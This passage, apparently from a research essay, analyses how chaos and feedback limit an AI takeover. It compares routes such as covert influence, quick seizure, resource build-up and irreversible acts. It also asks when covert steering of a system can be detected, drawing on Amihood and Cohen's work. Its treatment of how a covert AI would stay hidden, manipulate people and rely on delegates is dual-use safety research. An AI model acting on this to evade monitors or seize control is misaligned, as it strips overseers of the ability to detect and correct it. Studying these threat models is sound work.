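4. Gravity pulls the rod over with a torque of *Mgl* sin θ. For small angles cos θ is close to 1, so the vibration wins if

*a*²ω² > 2*gl*.

In other words, the pivot's top speed must exceed the speed an object reaches by falling a distance *l*. A 20 cm rod vibrating 100 times a second needs an amplitude of only 3.2 mm, and a jigsaw or an old electric shaver can hold up a light rod. If the top speed is about 2.3 times the minimum, the rod recovers even from a lean of almost 79°. The motor measures nothing, but for small leans the torque grows with the lean, as a feedback controller's correction would.

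Butikov also describes an upper limit, beyond which the vibration makes the rod flutter and lose its balance. The motor can hold the rod only in line with the vibration, so changing the rod's angle requires turning the motor.

A single upside-down pendulum is unstable but not chaotic. Choe, Benner and Kivshar, in *Chaos suppression in the parametrically driven Lorenz system*, applied the same averaging to Lorenz's butterfly equations. These are chaotic when a parameter *r* is above 24.74, and the experimenters set it to 28. They then multiplied *r* by 1 + *k* cos ω*t*, a vibration more than eight times as fast as the system's own motion. On average, the system then behaves as if *r* had the lower value

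*r*(effective) = *r*(1 − *r*σ*k*²/2ω²),

where σ is another parameter, equal to 10. With *k* = 3.5 the effective *r* is about 18, and in simulation the chaos stopped. An electronic circuit confirmed the theory, and fast random noise worked too. But the forcing was violent, since it swung *r* between −70 and 126, and faster vibrations need a proportionally larger *k*.

Weaker forcing can work if its frequency suits the system. In 1990 Lima and Pettini studied a chaotic oscillator already driven by a periodic force. They calculated that adding a small vibration of nearly the same frequency could stop the chaos. Fradkov and Evans (2002), in *Control of Chaos*, report that an experiment with a magnetoelastic device confirmed this.

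Mettin and Kurz, in *Optimized periodic control of chaotic systems*, had a computer search for weak signals that would make a simulated chaotic system repeat itself. Allowing the signal a more complicated shape cut its power by a factor of eleven. The two signals they compared peaked at about 1% of the system's own fastest rate of change. They moved the system from one cycle to another by switching between these signals, without measuring the system, although it sometimes took more than 300 periods of the signal to settle.

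Such signals have several limits. Designing them required a model of the system, although the computer had to calculate each signal only once. The resulting cycle usually follows part of the system's natural motion, so weak forcing cannot produce every outcome. Noise above a certain level destroyed the control, and the weaker of the two signals failed at about a twelfth of the noise the other could withstand. *Taming Chaotic Dynamics With Weak Periodic Perturbations* (2002) examined a version of the technique proposed for controlling friction at the nanoscale. Abbadi and Simiu concluded there that weak forcing works only in systems with very shallow potential wells, where little energy separates one resting state from another. Stronger forcing works in more systems. In 2002, Fradkov and Evans still considered it an open problem to determine in general when open-loop forcing will suppress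 chaos.

The forcing also has to be permanent, as *Partial control of chaos* (2018) notes, though a motor can supply it without the AI.

### Staying where the system is predictable

Heninger concluded from the pinball calculation that, in general, nobody can plan a consistently good strategy without predicting what will happen. In the comments, the writer Gwern pointed out that the conclusion would have been the same if the calculation had limited prediction to 120 or 1,200 bounces instead of 12, so the number did not support it. Gwern said elsewhere that expert players can go for days without losing a ball, until they are too tired to continue.

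Heninger had already conceded that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board, and Heninger called the result "a pretty boring game". AI Impacts likewise accepts that an AI could beat humans at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board.

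Heninger and Gwern agree about how experts play but disagree about which limit matters. Heninger's limit applies to predicting the ball's path among the disks, while Gwern cares about the score, which can rise indefinitely if the ball rarely goes among them. Gwern has the better argument about what an intelligent agent can achieve, because agents usually care about the score rather than the path. A commenter under *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made a similar point, that a well-behaved AI would offer plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

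On step 3, however, expert pinball supports Heninger. A player who keeps the ball in play for days has to watch it and work the flippers the whole time. Avoiding the chaos makes each correction easy, but the player still has to make the corrections. To walk away, the player would have to change the machine. One commenter suggested a fixed electromagnet at the bottom to stop the ball from falling between the flippers. Gwern's list of tricks includes paying a professional to play and gluing false numbers over the score display, which would work wherever the ball went.

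Gwern also argued that a system which is very sensitive at some points must be very insensitive elsewhere, so a controller need only avoid the sensitive points. This fits Lorenz's butterfly, which Liu and colleagues controlled with pushes on only a tenth of the steps. But it fails for the logistic map with *r* = 4, because each step doubles the error in the angle θ at every point, so there is no safe region.

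Other people can also restore the chaos. Some pinball ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that the designers wanted to stop experts from playing safe. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion proposed that agents could resist manipulation by basing their decisions on random numbers that the manipulator cannot influence.

### Changing averages and rules

The prediction horizon limits forecasts of particular events, but not of averages. RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, compares weather to the bubbles in a pot of boiling water and climate to the water's average temperature. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, but at about 90 °C at 2,500 metres, where the air pressure is lower. Carrying the pot up a mountain therefore lowers the temperature of the boiling water without any need to track the bubbles.

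A single change of this kind can permanently remove extreme values from the logistic map. When *r* = 4, *x* is above 0.975 on about one step in ten, and nobody can predict those steps far ahead. Lowering *r* to 3.9 leaves the map chaotic but prevents *x* from exceeding *r*/4, which is 0.975. Somebody can make this change once, without measuring *x*, and never adjust *r* again.

Carbon dioxide emissions keep the planet warmer without further action by the people who burned the fuel. *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (Solomon, Plattner and colleagues, 2009) found that the resulting climate change is largely irreversible for 1,000 years after emissions stop.

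Gwern's example is hurricane damage. Someone who wants to reduce it could try to steer the storms, or change tax and insurance policy decades in advance so that the government no longer subsidises holiday homes on the coast. The policy change would reduce the damage wherever the storms went.

The United States has tried something close to this. In 1982 it made certain stretches of coast ineligible for federal flood insurance, infrastructure money and disaster aid, without banning construction there. The policy did not require officials to forecast hurricanes. According to RFF's *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* (2024), these areas now have 83% fewer buildings per acre than comparable areas outside the programme, and flood insurance claims have fallen.

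The same study also shows how people respond to a rule. Building increased in neighbouring areas, and in some states development in the designated areas was higher than in the comparison areas, perhaps because state and local governments offered their own subsidies. An author who cared about those places would have had to notice this and change the policy.

Changing a system's averages also requires those averages to be otherwise stable. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* accepts that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are predictable, but describes two harder kinds. In non-stationary chaos the statistics change unpredictably, and in multistable chaos they depend on how the system started. Markets may be harder still, because traders look for patterns and act on them, which can make the patterns disappear.

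Even where this method works, it gives only coarse control. Policy on insurance can reduce the average cost of hurricanes, but it cannot determine which town the next one hits. An AI could act once and stop if its goal were similarly broad, but it would have to keep intervening to make a particular event happen on a particular day.

### Outcomes that are stable or irreversible

Some outcomes last because the system's ordinary motion cannot undo them. In the simplified pinball game used earlier to calculate information rates, only about 1% of uncontrolled balls are still in play after five bounces. A player needs a constant supply of information to keep the ball in play, but can end the game just by no longer steering it.

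Extinction is the clearest real example. The campaign against smallpox relied heavily on feedback, with health workers searching for new cases and vaccinating the people around them. The last natural case was in 1977. Since then, no one has had to keep correcting the number of infections, because it stays at zero by itself. A less extreme outcome can also last unaided if it is an attractor, since a controller needs no information to keep a system there.

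This exception has two limits. First, reaching the lasting outcome may take a great deal of steering, as eradicating smallpox did. Second, most clear examples are losses. An AI that wanted humans gone could stop steering once they were, but few irreversible states would suit an AI that wanted to run a complicated economy in a particular way.

An entrenched institution, like a loss, might last without further steering by its author. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes several ways advanced AI could make institutions and values last far longer than they ever have. Rulers who did not age would not have to hand over power. People might choose the preferences of their descendants, or make their own convictions unshakeable. If weapons strongly favoured defenders, whoever held territory could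 keep it indefinitely. Once people had invented all the major technologies, new inventions would no longer upset the existing order.

MacAskill is not very confident that these things will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to deserve attention now. In a comment under the summary, a reader fairly objects that if several such institutions had conflicting values, they might compete and evolve, and the outcome would not be fixed.

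An entrenched institution, unlike an extinct virus, depends on continuing feedback to remain stable. Guards, courts or machines keep detecting and suppressing challenges, so the institution's founder no longer has to supply that feedback.

### Leaving a controller behind

A person who sets a thermostat to 20 °C and goes on holiday leaves behind a delegated controller, which keeps measuring and correcting after the person who set it up has stopped. The data-rate theorem still applies, but the information now flows from the thermometer to the boiler. Someone who watched only the owner would see one turn of a dial and miss the boiler switching on and off all week.

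A delegated controller does not have to be intelligent. Gwern gives the example of the tokamak, a fusion reactor whose plasma would escape within milliseconds without control. The systems that contain the plasma are fast but not very smart. An AI could therefore leave behind a controller much simpler than a copy of itself, if the task were narrow enough.

Living things and organisations can handle broader tasks because they also repair and replace their own parts. An introduced species finds its own food and rebuilds its numbers after a bad year, and a company hires new managers when the old ones leave. The self-repairing agent imagined in the LessWrong discussion would be another example. The commenter called it an "agent glider", probably after the glider in the Game of Life, a small pattern that moves across a grid by re-forming itself every few steps.

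The weakness of delegation is that the delegate may pursue something other than its author's goal. In 1935 Australian officials released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they have sustained their own population ever since and spread across much of northern Australia.

A delegate that begins with the right aim can also lose it. If an organisation has a 2% chance each year of abandoning its founder's goal, the chance that it still pursues the goal after 50 years is about 36%. Software is less prone to this because a computer can copy it exactly, but an AI that keeps learning will change.

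Forethought describes a way to limit such drift in an institution that an AI enforces. The founders give the AI a constitution to enforce and store copies of the AI in several places. Somebody periodically reloads an original copy to check whether the AIs now in charge still have the goals they started with. The summary compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

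Such checks form a second feedback loop, which measures and corrects the delegate's aim. This loop can be much slower than the first. A controller that held back bad weather would need new measurements within about two weeks, but its maker might have to inspect it only once in several years. If the original copy does the inspecting, the maker need not return at all, but the original would have to judge situations that arose after it stopped learning.

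Like its own developers, an AI that relied on delegates would thus have to work out how to build a capable agent that keeps the intended goals. If it didn't trust its solution, it would have a reason to stay involved.

### What remains of the claim

The five methods leave different kinds of activity behind:

| Method | Who still measures | Who still acts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the chaos by forcing | Nobody | A motor or other fixed source | Few possible targets |
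| Avoiding the chaotic region | The player, unless the machine itself changes | The player, unless the machine itself changes | Some goals lie in the chaotic region |
| Changing averages or rules | Nobody, or whoever enforces the rule | Nobody, or whoever enforces the rule | No choice of particular events |
| Reaching an irreversible outcome | Nobody | Nobody | Mostly losses |
| Delegating | The delegate | The delegate | The delegate's aim may differ or drift |

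Step 3 therefore holds only in a narrower form. If a system remains chaotic, and the goal is to keep it on a particular path or in a state it would otherwise leave, then something must keep measuring and correcting it at intervals no longer than the prediction horizon. The AI has to do this itself only if it has no delegate it trusts to do so.

The AI must also stay involved until its chosen method works without it. This can be quick when the AI only has to change one setting, but the final global campaign against smallpox took about ten years to reach the last natural case.

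## Which routes to an AI takeover need continued steering

An AI takeover has to involve people and the markets and institutions they form. If these systems are chaotic, anyone who wants a particular outcome from them has to keep steering them or leave behind something that will. The evidence for chaos is good for nerve cells but ambiguous for whole brains and societies.

### Chaos in brains, traffic and markets

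In one of the clearest experiments that AI Impacts describes, researchers flashed a light at the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Below nine flashes a second, the retina's cells responded the same way to every flash. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. This repeated doubling is a classic route to chaos. In rabbits, by contrast, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned.

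Results for the whole brain are less clear. Researchers record its activity with an electroencephalogram (EEG), in which each electrode picks up the combined activity of millions of neurons. Some studies find signs of chaos in normal recordings, but others show that certain kinds of noise produce the same signs. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, but we can learn little from them about how people make decisions.

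Part of the difficulty is a shortage of data. To recognise chaos in a recording, a researcher looks for moments when the system was in nearly the same state and checks how fast the paths that followed diverged. If the range of each important variable is divided into ten, a system with three variables has 1,000 combinations and a system with ten has ten billion. A century of daily share prices contains only about 25,000 readings. Chaos in a system with many variables is therefore very hard to distinguish from noise.

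Traffic provides some of the best evidence of chaos among groups of people. Its flow can vary chaotically, and engineers try to design roads to prevent this. Some studies have also reported chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical, partly because traders tend to erase any pattern they find.

Chaos in the parts of a system doesn't always make the whole unpredictable. If some intermediate scale is not chaotic, small errors average out there and never reach the larger scales. For example, uncertainty about the state of a chaotic brain can double in under a second, but people still keep appointments they made months ago.

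Whether a disturbance's effects last matters more to a planner than whether it comes from chaos or noise. For example, a commuter who misses a train takes the next one and ends up at the same desk. The delay ruins a plan that depends on whom they sit next to on the train, but a plan that depends only on their being at work by noon needs no correction.

### How far ahead forecasters can see

Forecasting contests test the predictability of human affairs more directly. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten top AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In spring 2026 both teams answered 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March. All the questions resolved within about five months. The professionals beat the bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.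 *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for summer 2026, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. In August, with bots in five of the top ten places in a Metaculus contest, de Neufville (2026) judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that language models had come close to competing with the best human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the models could not compete with them.

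Skill still matters at this range. Wilson's combined forecast from all 274 bots, rather than only the best ten, trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. This suggests that the outcomes were at least partly predictable months in advance. Some of that predictability comes from inertia. In its standard instructions, Metaculus advises its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

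But the contests do not show that AI is extending the prediction horizon. They compare forecasters with one another over a few months, so a bot that matches people may not be able to predict any further ahead than they can. To measure the horizon, researchers would have to ask the same question at several distances in time and find how far ahead the forecasts still beat a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change. The near-tie could mean that bots and people are both close to the limit of what anyone could predict, or that the bots are about to overtake. If the bots pull clearly ahead, people failed to foresee some things because of ignorance rather than chaos.

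Someone who wants to steer also has to know what would happen *if* they acted, whereas contest questions are about what will happen. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

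Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to steer. A bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then persist afterwards. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict a bad economy if the opposition wins, even though the victory would not cause it. To test whether AI can separate causes from coincidences, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. Nobody can reload a real society, so an AI would often have to act and see what happened.

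Forecasters have been especially bad at predicting AI itself, which matters to anyone planning or preventing a takeover. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year, but AI solved one within months.

### Chaos, ignorance and opponents

A plan may need feedback because the system is chaotic, because the planner misunderstands the system, or because other people respond to the plan. These problems can occur together, but better knowledge helps much more with some than with others.

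Ignorance alone can ruin a plan, even in a system that is not chaotic. *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* gives the example of someone who plans every turn of the steering wheel in advance, then drives to work with their eyes closed. If the car points one degree away from the direction they assumed, it is about 1.75 metres off course after 100 metres, and soon leaves the road. The drift grows in proportion to distance, so halving the initial error lets the driver go twice as far before looking. In a chaotic system, halving the initial error delays the need for a correction by only one doubling time.

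Feedback can let a controller work with little knowledge of the system it controls. A thermostat, for example, needs no model of how heat moves through a house. But the controller does have to know in which direction its actions change the system. If turning the wheel left sends the car right and the driver doesn't know it, their corrections make things worse, however often they check the road. An AI trying to steer a society could make the same mistake if it confused correlation with causation.

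Opponents are a problem even for a planner with perfect information. In chess, both players see the whole board and know all the rules, so there is no measurement error for chaos to amplify, but nobody can reliably beat a good player with a list of moves written before the game. If the opponent has three sensible replies at each of ten moves, there are 59,049 sequences to prepare for. A player who had prepared for all of them would still have to look at the board to see which one was happening. If each reply required a different answer, that would take about 1.6 bits of information per move.

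Opponents may be the most important of the three reasons a takeover would need continued steering, because a takeover is by definition something people do not want. An AI might find a route that avoids chaotic systems, and it could reduce its ignorance by studying, but it could not study a decision that its overseers had not yet made. Random disturbances partly cancel out over time, but opponents choose the action that most damages the plan and can choose another when the AI adapts.

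Continued steering can therefore be necessary even if societies are not chaotic. How often the AI must check on events then depends on how quickly its opponents react, rather than on the Lyapunov time. It can wait weeks between checks if it is opposed by a committee that meets monthly, but may have less than a second if it is opposed by an automatic system that cuts off suspicious accounts.

This need also has limits, because an AI would not have to watch people who could no longer affect the outcome. People also can't deliberately oppose an AI whose aims they don't know, although they may still get in its way by accident. A covert AI therefore faces less opposition, but it has to keep checking that nobody has discovered it.

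### Does superior intelligence pay over long horizons?

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that superior intelligence is worth less the further ahead someone plans. In a complicated system, they say, even the best forecasts get worse over longer periods until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb. They call such systems chaotic, though not necessarily in the mathematical sense. An AI would therefore have its greatest advantage in work that others can judge soon after it is done, such as engineering, and a much smaller one in running a company or a country for decades.

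Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI with long-term goals would be competing with people who had powerful AI tools for short-term tasks, not with unaided people. They imagine one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and another run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have an overwhelming advantage.

Their evidence comes from tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. For each occupation, the table shows how far above the average man its future members scored.

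| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman take the lower scores of leaders as a sign that long-term decisions depend less on this kind of ability. This evidence is weak because, as AI Impacts points out, the scores would look the same if leaders also needed another quality, such as charisma, and employers had to trade one for the other. The figures for chief executives suggest the opposite conclusion, since scores rise with the size of the firm, and decisions in large firms presumably involve longer horizons and more people. One commenter under the essay also questioned the classification, since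 mathematicians may pursue a programme for decades while many companies concentrate on the next quarter.

AI Impacts agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of additional intelligence, but argues that the remaining advantage could be large because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Another commenter objected that an AI would need to find only one long-term strategy that worked, so showing that most such strategies fail is not enough. People who relied on AI tools to defend themselves would also have to be sure that the tools would act in their interests.

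Feedback is a further reply to Barak and Edelman's argument, because a controller that measures and corrects every week only has to forecast about a week ahead, however many years it runs. They expect intelligence to help most over such short horizons. Their argument therefore works well against elaborate plans made years in advance, but much less well against an AI that keeps adjusting. It supports the claim that an AI would have to keep steering, but it doesn't show that the AI would fail.

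People with AI tools could also make frequent corrections. The outcome would then depend on who noticed changes sooner and had better means to act on them, as well as who was more intelligent.

### What an AI would need to stay in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that are a "foregone conclusion", meaning those that would come about without any action, so nobody controls the sunrise. By the same definition, an AI that had brought about a permanent outcome would no longer be controlling it, because the outcome would last without further action.

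They argue that anyone in control needs four things. The first is the ability to set goals and change them when they fail. An AI that wanted power in general could drop a failing plan and take the next opportunity. It could therefore steer less precisely than one that wanted a particular law passed on a particular day, but it would still have to keep looking for opportunities.

Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough *variety*, which means a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances. A heater, for example, needs enough power for a blizzard and a thermostat that checks the temperature often enough. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will do in operation. This distinction matters for a covert AI, which would have to avoid many actions it was capable of, including the most forceful ones, to stay hidden.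 As with the logistic map, a controller limited to weak pushes must catch deviations earlier, so secrecy would make the AI correct more often.

Finally, an agent that works through others needs their goals to be close enough to its own. A delivery company sets its drivers' routes and pays bonuses for reaching targets, but leaves the driving to them. An AI that worked through people would have to do something similar and check whether the incentives were working.

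### Five routes compared

Of five broad routes to a takeover, covert influence over people depends most on continued steering, and a single irreversible act depends on it least. In the table, the *horizon* is how long a plan would stay on course without new information before chaos, ignorance or opponents ruined it. Nobody has measured the horizon for any route, so the comparison is rough.

| Route | Duration compared with the horizon | What the AI must learn on the way | What could end the need for steering |
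|---|---|---|---|
| Single nudge with distant effects | Much longer | It learns nothing, which is why it fails | A person or group that adopts the goal |
| Quick seizure of power | Shorter, if opponents react slowly | Whether each step has worked | Delegates who hold on to the power |
| Covert influence over people | Much longer | How people respond and whether they suspect anything | Organisations or beliefs that sustain themselves |
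| Slow build-up of resources | Longer, but partly through predictable systems | Prices, rules and the actions of rivals | Companies with their own managers |
| One irreversible act | The act may be shorter, and its result is permanent | Almost everything beforehand, little afterwards | The result itself |

A single nudge would probably fail even if its effects were fairly predictable. Suppose it starts a chain of 20 events, and the AI can predict each with 90% confidence. The chance that the whole chain goes to plan is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the AI could watch each event and retry once after a failure, with the same chance of success, the chance would rise to 82%. In a chaotic system the single nudge would do worse, because the AI's confidence would fall with every step. A nudge that persuaded somebody to adopt the AI's goal could succeed, but only because that person would then do the watching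 and retrying.

A quick seizure avoids this problem by finishing before the forecasts fail or anyone can respond. It could still involve a lot of feedback, since a fast AI might measure and correct thousands of times in that period. The preparation may be much slower. Barak and Edelman suggest that taking over the world might require setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories without being detected. An AI that had to do all this first would spend years on slower routes before the seizure began.

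An AI that took over would also have to keep what it had seized. Chin and colleagues summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between AI systems that actively exercise power over people and systems that undermine people's ability to get what they want. An AI that exercises power has to keep responding to resistance. A takeover that removed people's means of resisting could last longer without the AI's attention, provided people could not rebuild those means.

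Covert influence over people lasts many times longer than the horizon, and all three reasons for needing feedback apply to it. An AI might try to avoid that need by simulating a person, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that works. AI Impacts argues that chaos rules this out, because even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This may rule out predicting someone's exact thoughts, but an advertiser or a fraudster needs only a message that works often enough. AI Impacts suggested looking at how well the most effective human brainwashing works, but had not done so.

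Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation. They observe that being smarter than a dog doesn't help a person much in getting a bone from it. But the person can offer the dog meat in exchange, which suggests that an AI with money or favours to offer would not have to rely on persuasion alone.

Influencing many people can require less detailed steering than influencing one. If a message has a 55% chance of persuading any given person, predicting whether it will persuade a particular official is little better than a coin toss. Among 1,000 people who decide independently, it will almost always persuade between 52% and 58%. In practice people copy one another, which makes public opinion less predictable. And if only a few officials make the decision that matters, the AI cannot rely on averages.

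Building up resources is slow, but it tolerates longer gaps between corrections. Money in a savings account grows predictably, and a company can run for months without instructions from its owner. Savings would also help an AI absorb a bad month without responding immediately, so it could check less often as its resources grew. Rivals and regulators would still react, though, and the AI would need one of the other routes to turn its resources into a takeover.

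An irreversible act needs no steering once it has succeeded. The AI could not correct a mistake afterwards, so it would have to learn beforehand whether the act would work. It would also have to survive the result. An AI that depended on people to run power stations and replace broken computers would harm itself by removing those people, unless it had already arranged for machines to do their work. Those machines would be delegated controllers, and the AI would need to trust them before it acted.

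People could also lose control without any AI steering towards that end. Chin and colleagues describe earlier work by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) in which economies, cultures and states gradually stop serving human preferences as AI becomes more important to them. Each company or government might just be following its own incentives. No AI need have planned this or be steering events, so it would not be a takeover in the usual sense, and somebody looking for a hidden controller would find none.

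## Whether an observer can tell that a system is being steered

Suppose an AI has to keep steering some part of the world, and an observer sees neither the AI nor anything it sends or buys. The observer has only a record of the system being steered, such as a price, a river level or the share of people who support a law. Whether the observer can detect the steering from this record depends mainly on how the system would behave if left alone.

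### Two ways to be wrong

The observer has to decide whether the system was left alone or controlled. A *false alarm*, with probability α, is a verdict of "controlled" when nobody is steering, and a *miss*, with probability β, is a verdict of "left alone" when somebody is. An observer who never looks at the data can get α + β = 1, for example by tossing a coin or never raising the alarm. A test is useful only if it brings the sum below 1.

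Even when error rates are low, most alarms can be false. Suppose one of a thousand markets is under secret control, and an observer tests all of them with α and β both at 5%. The test will probably flag the controlled market, along with about 50 others.

### An unstable system that stays put

Amihood and Cohen (2022), in *Covertly Controlling a Linear System*, apply this kind of test to a system with a single variable:

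*X*(*n* + 1) = *aX*(*n*) + *Z*(*n*) − *U*(*n*)

Each step multiplies the state *X* by a fixed number *a*. Random noise *Z* then disturbs it, and the controller, if there is one, subtracts a correction *U*. The observer knows *a* and the statistics of the noise, and sees *X* but not *U*.

If |*a*| > 1, the system is unstable, and *X* grows without bound when nobody intervenes. Amihood and Cohen prove that no controller can stabilise such a system without being detected. "Stabilise" means keeping the average of |*X*|^γ below some constant *c*, where γ is a positive power. The observer must know *c* and see *X* without error, and can then make α + β as small as they like by waiting long enough.

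The proof requires only one look. After *n* steps, the observer compares |*X*| with a threshold *M* and decides "left alone" if it is larger and "controlled" if it is smaller. A miss happens only when a controlled system strays beyond *M*, which is rare if *M* is large. A false alarm happens only when an uncontrolled system is still near zero by chance, which becomes less and less likely as time passes. If the system starts at zero and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the observer has to wait about

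*n* = (1/ln|*a*|) ln(*M*√(*a*² − 1)/σ*q*)

steps, where *q* depends on the false alarm rate the observer accepts and is about 0.063 for a rate of 5%.

Suppose *a* = 1.9, σ = 1, and the controller keeps *X* to a typical size of 2. With *M* = 8.9, both errors are below 5% after nine steps, by which time an uncontrolled system would typically be about 200 away from zero. Making both errors ten times smaller takes only five more steps. If *a* is 1.01 instead, the same test takes about 300 steps to get both errors below 5%.

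The number ln|*a*| is this system's Lyapunov exponent, so the observer's wait has the same form as the prediction horizon. The faster errors grow, the sooner an open-loop plan would fail and the sooner the observer can tell that something is preventing the failure.

If a broom stays upright with its lower end hidden behind a screen, an observer can tell that something is holding it up. But the broom's position doesn't reveal whether that something is a hand. A vibrating motor that measures nothing can also hold up a rod, and so can a delegated controller whose maker left long ago.

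### Changes that no test can find

If |*a*| < 1, disturbances die out on their own, so a system staying put is not evidence of control. Amihood and Cohen prove that some interference with such a system can escape every possible test. For example, suppose somebody changes *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 and the noise follows a bell curve. With 11 readings or fewer, no method can bring α + β below about 0.80, even if the observer sees *X* perfectly and knows which change to look for.

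This protection depends on the size of the change and on how long the observer watches, a qualification that Amihood and Cohen (2024) added to the abstract of the journal version. By a standard estimate, the observer could tell 0.5 from 0.6 with about 750 readings, with both error rates near 5%. But if each value of *X* depends only weakly on the one before, a single intervention may stay hidden however long anyone watches.

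Amihood and Cohen also prove that, even in a stable system, the observer will catch a crude controller that detects only whether *X* is positive or negative and makes corrections of a fixed size. The observer calculates the *residual*, *X*(*n* + 1) − *aX*(*n*), which is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. Without a controller the residual is pure noise, so if it varies more than the noise should, something else is acting on the system. With *a* = 0.5 and noise spread evenly between −1 and 1, their formula gives about 1,000 readings to bring α + β below 0.1.

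### How much of this carries over to chaos

A chaotic system combines the two cases. Small errors grow, as they do when |*a*| > 1, but the system stays within bounds even without being steered. The observer therefore can't take boundedness as a sign of steering, which rules out Amihood and Cohen's threshold test.

Holding such a system on an unstable periodic orbit is still easy to notice. At *r* = 3.9, for example, the uncontrolled logistic map stays within 0.005 of its fixed point for 20 steps only if it starts within about 0.000000025 of it. That should happen about once in 20 million steps, so an observer who sees it can be fairly sure that something is holding the map there. In a continuous system, the change is also visible in the frequencies of the motion, because periodic motion concentrates its power at one frequency and its multiples, while chaos spreads it over a broad range. *Self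 Control of Chaotic Dynamics using LTI Filters* compares the frequencies before and after control for the Rössler equations, another standard chaotic model.

Steering a system from one ordinary chaotic motion to another is much harder to see. In *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, Dubé and Després recall an old argument that nobody can control chaos, because small disturbances lead only to other chaotic motions. Experiments have shown that chaos can be controlled, but the argument's premise helps explain why an observer may notice nothing after a small push.

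A theorem called the shadowing lemma gives a similar result for chaotic systems in which every direction stretches or shrinks exponentially. If small pushes disturb such a system at every step, its path still stays close to one it could have followed from a slightly different start with no pushes. An observer whose measurements are too coarse to tell the two paths apart cannot rule out that nobody interfered. The unaided path may be very improbable, though, as in the example of the logistic map staying at its fixed point for 20 steps.

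A system's behavior can become increasingly improbable even when the system never leaves its natural range. In Miyoshi and Sun's successful runs, the butterfly system stayed for 8,000 steps in a wing that it normally leaves after about 170. If it switched wings at random, a stay of 500 steps would have a probability of about 5%, and one of 8,000 steps would practically never happen.

Weaker steering takes longer to notice. If a controller raises the chance of some recurring outcome from 50% to 90%, an observer needs 13 independent cases to get the chances of a false alarm and of a missed detection both below 5%. If the controller raises it only to 60%, the observer needs about 265.

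An observer with a good model can also check each step separately. *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016) points out that in a system without randomness, any action that changes the output is completely distinguishable from normal operation. Control can therefore go undetected only if noise, measurement error or the observer's ignorance of the system conceals it. Chaos makes control little harder to detect over a single step, because errors have had no time to grow.

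In the earlier example of a correction to the logistic map, the controller moved the next value of *x* by 0.0057. If an observer measures *x* to within 0.0005, measurement error alone can make their one-step forecast differ from the next reading by at most about 0.0015, so the correction stands out. But if they measure only every tenth step, their forecast error grows to about 0.3, and they can't detect the correction. Like the controller, the observer has to measure at intervals shorter than the prediction horizon. An observer with worse sensors than the controller's would also miss the later, much smaller corrections.

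The evidence for these claims differs a good deal in strength:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nobody can secretly stabilise an unstable linear system, given a clean view and a known bound | Proved |
| In a stable linear system, some interference escapes every test | Proved, for noise that follows a bell curve |
| In some chaotic systems, small pushes keep the system close to a path it could have followed unaided | Proved |
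| Holding a chaotic system on an unstable periodic orbit is conspicuous | Calculated for the logistic map, by analogy for others |
| Choosing among ordinary chaotic motions can go unnoticed | By analogy with stable linear systems |
| The same holds for economies and public opinion | By analogy only |

### Disturbing the system to see what corrects it

An observer who can disturb the system can use a more direct test, which psychologists who treat behaviour as feedback control call the test for the controlled variable. As *To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes it, the observer guesses which quantity somebody is controlling and disturbs that quantity. If something removes the effect of the disturbance, this supports the guess, and if the effect persists, the observer tries another quantity.

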